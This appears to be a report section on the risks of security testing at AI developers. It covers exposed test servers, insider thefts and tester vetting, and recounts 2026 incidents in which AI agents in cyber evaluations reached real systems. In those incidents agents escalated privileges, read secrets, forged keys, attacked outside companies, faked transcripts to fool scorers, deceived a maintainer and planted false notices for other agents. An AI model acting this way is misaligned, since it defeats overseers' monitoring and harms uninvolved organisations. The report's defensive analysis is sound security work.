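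The 20% figure is rough because Pentera entered only servers on the three big cloud platforms but gives the share as a fraction of all 616 DVWA copies it discovered. If some of those copies were on servers it never entered, the share among the copies it examined is higher. Pentera cannot say whether intruders had also reached the machines at Cloudflare, F5 and Palo Alto Networks, because those companies had closed the holes before it began looking for traces.

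Pentera sells products for testing security, and its article invites readers to book a demonstration, so it benefits if exposed systems seem common. But the search relied on services that anyone can use, and Pentera has published its search tool, so a sceptic could repeat the count. The method also created a security risk, because Pentera broke into strangers' servers and for a time held working credentials to their cloud accounts, which would have been valuable to anyone who broke into Pentera.

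Pentera's scan counted only the training applications that were still exposed, not those that their owners had taken down on time. If companies had put 20,000 online over the years, the 1,926 it found would mean that they forgot roughly one in ten, but the data also fit a total of two million, which would mean one in a thousand. Many of these applications probably had nothing to do with a penetration test, so the study can't tell us how many are left behind per test. It does show that security companies forget their own test equipment, and that intruders find such machines without needing to know whose they are.

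### Client data in malware collections

In August 2019 BlackBerry's Cylance threat intelligence team published *Thin Red Line*, a study of what penetration testers leave exposed. The team examined more than two dozen well-known companies offering penetration tests, from small specialists to very large firms. BlackBerry's *Research Lifts the Veil on Penetration Testing Practices that Undermine Industry Goals* (2019) reports that the team found client data widely exposed in "semi-public repositories", which include collections of malicious software that security companies and researchers use to share suspicious files. MSSP Alert's *New Report*, a summary by the team itself, lists airports, healthcare organisations, banks, technology companies and US federal agencies among the clients affected.

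The testers' own implants, phishing messages and command servers exposed the data. Testers often build these for one particular client, so a file may contain the client's name, the addresses of its internal machines or even a password. A defender who finds a strange file and does not know about the test has good reason to submit it for analysis to a shared collection, where other subscribers can download it.

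That creates a problem for covert tests of AI developers, because telling the defenders which files belong to the testers would spoil the test. A standing rule that staff analyse suspicious files in-house would not spoil it, and would also avoid alerting a real attacker who watches these collections to see whether anyone has found the malware. Testers can help by leaving client details out of their implants wherever the implants will work without them.

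One case in the study involved a group that another security company had described as an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, often one working for a state. Cylance's team found that the group was a Brazilian security firm that openly sold penetration tests. The firm had probably taken more than 200 megabytes of sensitive data about a country's air traffic control system, which the team found in a malware collection. The files came from reconnaissance, when testers are still learning about their target. A test can therefore expose a client before the testers reach the client's most valuable assets.

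Cylance's team also found that several states and criminal groups were using hacking tools that testers had written. This danger became better known in 2020, when hackers stole the tools of FireEye, a US security firm.

BlackBerry used the word "widespread", but neither the announcement nor the summary gives a figure. The study started from the testers' files and worked back to the clients, so a test that exposed nothing would not have shown up. The link between the Brazilian firm and the air traffic data is only "likely". BlackBerry sold security software and was promoting the study at the Black Hat conference, so it had an interest in alarming findings. Still, these firms were well known, so it is hard to blame the exposures on amateurs.

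WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, encouraged its members to use the study when asking prospective testers how they protect data. AI developers can do the same, and they might also ask each testing firm which of its old files are already in these collections. The developer's own analysts can check the answer before the contract starts.

### Testers as victims

Attackers also target testers directly. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes a campaign by an unidentified attacker, whom the researchers named MUT-1244. When a software flaw becomes public, somebody usually publishes a program that demonstrates it, and testers download the program to try on their clients' systems. MUT-1244 exploited this practice by publishing demonstration programs that also infected the computer of whoever ran them.

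Datadog's researchers identified 49 malicious repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Services that track software flaws had automatically listed several of them, which made them look more trustworthy. The same attacker also emailed academics about a supposed update for high-performance computers, using a list of 2,758 addresses. Both methods installed the same malicious software, which copied private login keys, Amazon cloud credentials and the history of commands typed on the machine.

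The victims included penetration testers, security researchers and criminals. Datadog puts the number of victims in the hundreds in its article's summary but in the dozens in the body, where it adds that dozens of machines were still infected at the time. The attacker was evidently careless with credentials too, and had left access keys for the stolen files in the malware. This is apparently how Datadog's researchers learned so much about who had lost what.

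News coverage focused on a much larger number, the more than 390,000 credentials stolen. These were apparently logins for websites that run on WordPress, a popular publishing system. They did not come from testers' clients. Datadog has high confidence that other attackers already held them, probably after stealing or buying them. To find out which logins still worked, those attackers ran them through a checking program rigged to send copies to MUT-1244. Datadog did not check whether the logins were valid. SecureWorld (2024) is less clear about who held them, describing the checker as a tool that both security professionals and criminals use. But Datadog's later newsletter, *Threat Actor Publishing Fake GitHub PoCs, Effective Remote Work Habits* (2025), again attributes the leaked credentials to a malicious actor.

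The smaller thefts matter more for model weights, because a tester's login keys may open a client's systems and the command history may show how the tester reached them. Datadog does not report any break-in at a client that began with keys stolen from a tester, or say how many testers ran the programs safely or avoided them. The case shows that attackers target testers and sometimes succeed, but not how likely a given tester is to become a victim. Datadog has a commercial interest because it sells security monitoring, but others can check its long list of the malicious accounts and repositories.

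Seven years earlier, McGrew had told testing teams to read new demonstration programs before using them and check them for backdoors. MUT-1244 made that difficult, in one case by hiding the malicious code in a file of 45,000 lines. It is safer to try each new program first on an isolated machine with no client data or credentials. This applies even if the developer lends the testers laptops, because a malicious program running on one is already inside the developer's defences.

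## Incidents of 2026 in which AI cyber evaluations reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. The tests were cyber evaluations, not tests of a developer's defences, and nobody had asked the agents to look for model weights. The incidents are relevant to protecting weights because an authorised attacker went much further than anyone had planned and left behind access that others could use. The disclosures also include dates and counts, which most accounts of what tests leave behind lack.

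An agent that escapes its sandbox does not take its weights with it, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the sandbox only carries out the model's commands. To steal the weights, the agent would have to gain access to the machines that hold them, as a human intruder would.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and that could connect to the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used this shared service to post messages to each other, reach the internet and finally get into OpenAI's research systems.

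The problem began in training runs, where an agent left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents were using a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden connections at about that time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the agents' message board.

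On June 26, agents under evaluation made themselves administrators of Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. An alert followed the next day. Staff traced it to the evaluation but did not stop the evaluation, and agents kept their access until Artifactory failed on July 4. Responders then rebuilt the service, withdrew a credential that many runs had shared, and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet.

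The repairs fixed particular flaws but did not remove the agents' reasons to look for flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

Between July 10 and 13, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software and credentials they had found on the public internet to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The agents sent commands to the servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, where a script collected the commands and posted the results, including temporary credentials. Agents in another test run read four of these result files without accessing the servers, and anyone else who found the dataset could have done the same.

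Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The companies did not realise until July 20 that they were probably investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

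### A key left in storage

On July 19, in a separate evaluation run, agents using a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage that required no login. It included the key Artifactory used to sign its digital passes, the means to decrypt that key, and code for forging passes. The new agents forged an administrator's pass, and Artifactory accepted it. The material was probably six days old, since earlier agents had stolen a signing key on July 13.

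A leftover key is harder to deal with than a leftover account. CIS's comparison of account lists would miss a key in a storage folder. Whoever holds the key can create a new administrator at any time, without keeping an implant on the system. Deleting the file may not help, because somebody may have copied it, so the developer has to replace the key. OpenAI found that one evaluation run had led to a signing key being sent to an external site.

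The agents moved on from Artifactory to the systems around it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud vault for passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Agents also became administrators of a research cluster and set up public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. An agent solved its exercise at 17:34, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

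The public entry points in these incidents most resemble the danger posed by a weight-security test, because an outsider who knew nothing of the evaluation might have used them to get in. OpenAI does not report that anyone did.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of programs that agents had started. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Later they removed Artifactory from that environment. This is the safest response when nobody can be sure of having found everything the agents left behind, though few clients of a penetration test would go that far.

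### What OpenAI says about weights

OpenAI's technical report mentions weights only in its account of the company's response. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved and locking down the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It moved the family's checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training) to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. The accompanying summary adds that OpenAI is tightening access to weights, but gives no details.

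OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products work, but it does not say whether the agents could have read any model's weights or whether they tried.

OpenAI's response looks more like an attempt to stop a dangerous model from running than a reaction to theft. If OpenAI had suspected that intruders had reached its weight storage, it would have had reason to change the keys for every model there, but it mentions doing so for only one family. The agents' recorded reasoning was also about passing exercises. But they had read 956 secrets, and OpenAI does not say whether any of those protected weights. From what OpenAI has disclosed, a theft of weights seems unlikely, but the agents may have been able to reach them.

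Finding every copy was also difficult. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. On July 29, six days after the reported lockdown and with the whole company working on the incident, staff found one more checkpoint from the same family that still had a little traffic, and shut it down. A developer that cannot quickly list every place where its weights are stored will also struggle to tell testers which systems to avoid, or to check afterwards that no extra copy exists.

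### The outside review and the faked records

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication.

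The agreed scope ended on July 13, six days before agents took over OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its account of what happened inside its network, but no independent review of this part of the incident, the part closest to the model weights, has appeared.

METR's most useful finding for security tests is that agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small trials, apparently meant to prepare for fooling an automated scorer, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs.

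METR had too much material to read by hand, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in their work and could not rule out deliberate deception. The approximate totals are probably sound, because METR checked its data in several ways, but its account of why agents acted as they did deserves more caution.

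### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. In four of those runs, Claude attacked the same company. All three incidents involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that builds cyber evaluations.

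Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so no agent had to break out to reach real systems. Anthropic also did not specify in the instructions which systems Claude could attack. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.

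In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library that programmers around the world use. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. A file that a tester makes public can therefore harm people unconnected with the test.

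In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually kept going, so the developer should not count on an agent stopping itself.

Anthropic began its search on July 23 and halted all cyber evaluations that day. It told Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations on July 27. The two it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

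Anthropic had used AI agents to search for runs with possible internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, its staff found a set of transcripts that the agents had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

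In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. In its September account, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had left out.

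Anthropic said in July that these evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. It did not name weights, but they would surely count as sensitive. It also said that Claude had not exfiltrated itself in any of the three incidents, which normally means copying its own weights elsewhere. This assurance is clearer than OpenAI's, and it is plausible because the agents were working in an outside firm's test environment, but it is still the company's own word, given a week after the search began. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

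Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the companies concerned, but outsiders can still work out withheld details from public traces. *Edition 14* of a newsletter for online investigators (Hakan, 2026) describes how a member of an internet group that looks for traces of AI agents correctly identified the malicious package. A testing firm that removes names from its report also has to consider what its testers left in public view.

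### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access to see what they could do with a human attacker's resources. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve exercises on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the intended limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, Anthropic's own model, took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

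In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

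One agent also left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on AISI's technical report, counts 145 GitHub repositories and 33 software releases from a single run. A human tester could hardly leave that much to clean up in a few days.

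Some of the leftovers were messages meant to influence whoever read them. In a diagram from the technical report that Willison (2026) describes, one agent leaves a fake automated notice for the next AI agent, falsely stating that the first agent's malicious code has been approved and only needs merging. If a developer uses AI agents both to attack and to defend, a message like this could mislead the defenders' agents after the test, and deleting accounts and implants would not remove it.

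AISI stopped the agents much sooner than OpenAI did. On July 28, three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people they had contacted. AISI says no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems.

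### Causes, detection and clean-up compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | Flaws in an internal service | A connection left open by mistake | Deliberate access |
| What led to the halt | A security alert, after earlier warnings | A search of old transcripts | An alert about outgoing traffic |
| Time from first known breach of limits to the halt | About eight weeks | About six months | Three days |
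| Main clean-up | Removed accounts, rebuilt the cluster | Notified victims; the software library had already removed the package | Removed files and accounts with GitHub |

*Times run from May 26, January and July 25. OpenAI's includes training runs.*

AISI had the loosest set-up but detected its incident the fastest. This was partly luck, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and Tor traffic stands out. AISI admits that it had only general network monitoring and did not monitor the evaluation itself, so ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

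Anthropic's transcripts contained the evidence, but nobody had looked for it. OpenAI's alarms worked and its staff investigated them, but OpenAI still let the run continue in June. A developer that learned only from Anthropic's case might add more monitoring, which would not have corrected OpenAI's decision to continue.

### What carries over to tests of weight security

None of the three organisations has reported losing weights, and the agents were looking for answers to exercises. The incidents are weak evidence about human testers, who would normally stop and call the client if they came across an unknown company's server. They are stronger evidence about AI agents as testers, although the developers' usual safeguards were off, and a developer could keep some of them on when testing its own defences.

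Agents went out of bounds in about 8% of AISI's runs and 0.004% of those in Anthropic's first review. These rates are not directly comparable, because all of AISI's runs had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted runs that could have had it and does not say how many did. Neither rate is an estimate of the chance that a test of weight security would go wrong.

The risk from leftover credentials applies much more directly to security tests of AI developers, because a human thief can use a key left in a storage folder as easily as an agent can. After a test, a developer should replace every password and key that the testers could have read, whether or not they report having read it. Replacing 956 secrets is a big job, which is a good reason to limit what testers can read.

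Under OpenAI's revised alarm rule, responders should pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would also help a control team, provided that nobody counts an alert as false just because it came from a test, as the June alert did.

A control team also needs records that the testers cannot change. Matching each alarm to the testers' log works only if the log is accurate, and METR's faked transcripts show that an AI agent's log may not be. The team can instead record network traffic and commands on separate machines. An agent's explanations can also mislead an automated monitor that reads them. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents, they missed the malicious package because they relied on Claude's reasoning that everything was a simulation.

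Before any run, the developer should check the boundary by trying to connect to outside systems from the testers' machines. This takes little time and would probably have revealed the open connection at Irregular. Anthropic has since set security requirements for its partners, but developers still need this check to see whether such requirements are met.

Agents at OpenAI strayed most when they could not solve their exercise, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. This is the hardest lesson to apply when testing weight security, because the developer hopes the defences will make the task impossible. An agent told to reach the weights would then be in the same situation that led to trouble in 2026. The developer can reduce this risk by telling the agent exactly which systems it may attack, giving it a way to stop, and counting "I could not get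 in" as a successful result.

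## Cases in which testers or suppliers were the leak, and how testers are vetted

The AI agents of 2026 went out of bounds because they were trying to finish an exercise, but human testers may have other motives, such as money. Nobody has publicly accused a hired tester of stealing model weights, though people in similar positions of trust have stolen other things, and thieves have robbed a testing firm. The AI developers Mistral and Anthropic have also had trouble with trusted outsiders, but only Mistral lost weights, and neither case is known to have involved a security test.

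### FireEye's stolen tools

In December 2020 FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored group had stolen the tools FireEye's red team used to test clients' defences. They ranged from simple scripts to whole platforms resembling Metasploit, and many were already public. None contained a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

FireEye immediately published countermeasures to help other companies detect the tools, along with a list of the flaws they should fix first. It later told the US Congress that it had published more than 500 countermeasures and had seen no evidence of any attacker using the tools. FireEye had discovered the break-in itself, and its investigation led to the discovery of the SolarWinds operation.

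According to DW's *FireEye says it was breached by state-backed hackers* (2020), the thieves who took FireEye's tools mainly looked for information about government customers. An AI developer should worry more about the theft of client information than of tools. FireEye could make the tools less useful by telling everyone how to spot them, but only the client can neutralise a stolen network diagram or list of its unrepaired flaws, and only if it hears about the theft quickly. The contract should therefore require the testing firm to report any break-in within a day or so, even before it knows whether the thieves took that client's files.

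FireEye blamed outside attackers, so stricter vetting of its testers would not have prevented the theft.

### The HackerOne employee

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their software. In 2022 an employee who sorted the incoming reports resubmitted some of them to the same customers under the alias "rzlr", to collect rewards for other people's discoveries. The employee had access to the reports from April 4 to June 23, according to The Stack (2022).

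The scheme ended because a customer complained on June 22 about an intimidating message sent outside the platform. The customer doubted that two people had found the same flaw by chance. According to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*, the employee had contacted seven customers. HackerOne dismissed the employee, improved its logging, separated customers' data more strictly and promised to hire more people to look for insider threats.

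HackerOne concluded from its logs that the employee had seen only what the job allowed. The problem is hard to solve with permissions, because people who sort reports have to read them. Whoever writes the final report on a test of an AI developer must also read the findings.

The employee was also easy to catch. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, points out that passing the flaws to attackers would have been harder to detect. Customers would have received no strange message to complain about.

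### The head of Trenchant

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws in software and sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. It is not a testing firm, but its staff have the same skills as testers and handle equally dangerous material. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager during that time, stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. He was sentenced to more than seven years in prison in February 2026.

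Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). He then used a personal computer to remove anything that pointed to him or the company. As a "super user", he could also see all activity and logs on the network.

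In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant began an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee it. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the inquiry led Trenchant to dismiss one of Williams's subordinates, who denied taking anything. Williams signed another contract with the broker in June 2025 and delivered the code days before a voluntary interview with the FBI. In that interview he described the easiest way for an insider to get code off the network, which turned out to be the method he had used. Agents confronted him in August with his contracts and payment receipts.

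Two terabytes of weights would fit on a portable drive, as Trenchant's code did. RAND suggests limiting how much data the servers can send over the network, but that would not stop someone who can plug in a drive, so a developer needs to block both routes.

The inquiry also shows why a developer that suspects a leak during a test should not let the testing firm's managers investigate it, and should keep the logs where neither they nor the testers can change them. The same restrictions should apply to members of the developer's own control team who had access to whatever leaked.

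### Incident responders who joined the attackers

Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Companies hit by it often hire specialists to restore their systems and negotiate with the attackers. In 2023 three of these specialists carried out ransomware attacks of their own. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, and Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were negotiators at DigitalMint.

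According to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, Goldberg, Martin and a third man agreed to give the operators of the BlackCat ransomware 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, and the three men split what was left after the operators' share. Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and both received four-year sentences in 2026.

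Martino did far more damage through his job as a ransomware negotiator. He told BlackCat attackers what his clients were willing to pay and how much their insurance covered. In one case he advised an attacker to keep refusing offers until Martino had found out the client's maximum. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that five clients paid a total of $75.3 million, including nearly $26.8 million from a nonprofit. The authorities have seized about $10 million of his assets, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

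A dishonest tester could work in the same way, telling a thief which flaw the developer has not repaired and which nights the security team is short-staffed, without copying any weights. The developer can search its logs for the tester's accounts and find nothing wrong, because the thief uses a different route in and may wait months after the test.

### Lost weights at Mistral and unauthorised use at Anthropic

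In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it soon appeared on the message board 4chan. The French developer Mistral confirmed that the model was its own. VentureBeat quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

The leaked file was a quantised copy, which stored each weight with fewer bits so that the model could run on less powerful machines. It still came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mensch called it an old model, and Mistral seems to have treated the leak lightly, since he suggested that the poster give Mistral credit and did not demand that the file be taken down. The leak still put a working copy of the model's weights outside Mistral's control.

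The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark. If each recipient's copy has its own mark, the developer can find out who leaked it, although Mensch did not say that Mistral identified the customer this way. A watermark may deter an employee from leaking a copy, but it can't recover one that has already leaked.

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group had used the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from the AI training company Mercor.

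No account suggests that the group obtained the weights, although the headline calls this a leak. Its members could send requests to the model and read the answers. Anthropic can end such access by closing an account or changing a key, whereas Mistral had no equivalent remedy. Unauthorised use can still do serious harm while it lasts, and this had lasted about two weeks when Bloomberg reported it.

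Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that the activity went further (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). TNW blames the access on the gap between the controls on Anthropic's own systems and those on its supplier's.

Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that the group exploited shared accounts and keys belonging to suppliers with access for penetration testing. If that is right, this is the closest case to a leak through testers at a frontier developer. But the claim comes from one trade outlet, and Anthropic has not named the supplier. Either way, shared accounts are a bad idea because the logs cannot show which person used them.

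Suppliers' software can also let intruders in. According to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026), AI agents took under 12 hours to reach Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in October 2026. Outside researchers at Cathedral were behind the attempt. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that they saw internal messages and details of salaries and job offers, and that Anthropic closed the access the same day. Anthropic says they did not reach source code or weights, but a list of employees and their pay would help a thief decide whom to bribe.

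### What vetting covers

A basic background check confirms someone's identity and looks at past jobs and criminal convictions. A security clearance goes further, and the British level called Security Check, for instance, also covers credit history and the security service's records. A private company cannot usually obtain a clearance for someone just because it wants one, so a developer that wants cleared testers has to hire a firm that already has them.

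One way to find such a firm in Britain is CHECK, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority. It approves companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure. CREST is a non-profit body that accredits security firms in many countries and examines individual testers. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 contains the detailed rules for realistic attack tests at important financial firms, including who may carry them out. (The US military certifies its own red teams separately.)

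| | CHECK | CREST | Regulation 2025/1190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual testers | Security clearance and proof of skill | Exams and a code of conduct | A manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years' each |
| The testing firm | NCSC approval | Review of its procedures, including how it protects data | Five references from earlier tests |
| Main strength | Examines the person's background | Tests technical skill | Demands a record of similar work |

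None of these three vetting methods was designed for AI developers. A developer could combine them by asking for cleared staff from an accredited firm with references from tests of similar difficulty. But few firms would qualify, and those few would become attractive targets for anyone trying to steal weights.

Exams address the danger of honest mistakes, such as insecure implants and forgotten accounts, which cause much of the exposure from a test. They cannot show that a tester is honest, as clearances are meant to, and a dishonest expert is more dangerous than a dishonest beginner. McGrew's review of training material gives a developer good reason to care about skill, and to ask whether the exam covered keeping the client's data safe or only how to break in.

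References are better evidence of a tester's competence and reliability than of its honesty, because a client that doesn't know a tester stole from it will still give a good reference. A developer can learn more from references by asking what the testers left behind and how long the clean-up took.

The EU regulation also requires testers to have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. An insurer may ask useful questions before it sells the policy, and a payout would help pay for an investigation, but it would not recover the weights. Compensation can also fall well short of the loss. Zero Day reports that a court ordered Williams to pay $11.3 million in total, about a third of the $35 million that prosecutors wanted.

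Conflicts of interest usually get too little attention. Under the EU regulation, testers may not work for the client's defenders at the same time or provide other services that would create a conflict. For an AI developer, the obvious conflict arises when the testing firm also works for a rival. Testers may learn how the developer trains its models and be tempted to use that knowledge elsewhere, even if they never steal a file. The developer can ask for a list of the firm's AI clients and insist on different staff for each.

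Vetting a firm also does little good if the firm then gives the work to someone else. The person in the Mythos case worked for a contractor, and Anthropic may never have met the people involved. A developer should approve each tester by name and forbid the firm to replace them or hire subcontractors without the developer's consent.

### Who would have passed

At least one of the offenders had passed the kind of checks that developers might rely on. HackerOne said that its usual background, criminal and reference checks had failed to screen out its dishonest employee. HackerOne's *Compliance & Trust* still lists a criminal background check for every employee. HackerOne had earlier told a US Senate committee that its clients could demand similar checks on the outside researchers who report flaws.

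DigitalMint says it used background checks too. Martino had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, and two other firms. CyberScoop reports from court records that he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. A background check can find convictions, but he apparently had none. DigitalMint says it did not know that he and Martin were already involved in ransomware schemes when it hired them, according to CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks*.

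Williams would probably have passed almost any vetting, and in 2021 he would have looked like an excellent candidate to test an AI developer's defences. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). His work included checking whether security products were safe enough for classified networks. He must have held a clearance at that time, though the agency would not tell The Nightly whether he still had one (*Peter Williams*).

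Goldberg is the most likely exception. According to court records, he told the FBI that he had joined the scheme to get out of debt. The credit check in a security clearance might have revealed his debts, if he already had them at the time. But many honest people are in debt, and a firm that rejected them all would lose a lot of good testers.

Checks could also continue after hiring. Martino and his wife bought a bayfront house for $1.79 million in February 2024, 14 months before DigitalMint learned of the investigation. The purchase might have raised questions if anyone had been monitoring his finances. Williams's spending would have been harder to interpret, because he earned more than $775,000 in 2024 and could plausibly afford an expensive house.

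Neither Mistral nor Anthropic has published what checks its outsiders had gone through. It is hard to imagine a check that would have screened them out, because a criminal record check doesn't reveal enthusiasm or curiosity about new models, and many good applicants to testing firms share those traits.

Identity is simpler to check, and vetting could clearly improve here. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. The company had held four video interviews, checked references and run a background check, but all of these concerned the identity the applicant presented. KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary* (2024) says the new employee's computer began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived, but that the company lost no data. A developer can prevent this trick by meeting every tester in person and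 inspecting their documents before giving them an account.

### Why the cases understate both vetting and theft

These failures don't show that vetting is useless. Anyone who betrays a client has to get the job first, so every insider case involves someone who passed whatever checks there were. Suppose ten dishonest people apply to test AI developers and vetting rejects six of them. Vetting has removed most of the danger, but if the other four are caught, only their cases will be reported, and vetting will seem to have failed every time.

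No one can estimate from six cases how risky testers are, because nobody has counted the people who held similar positions in these years and stole nothing. There must be a great many of them, so the risk from any one tester may be very small.

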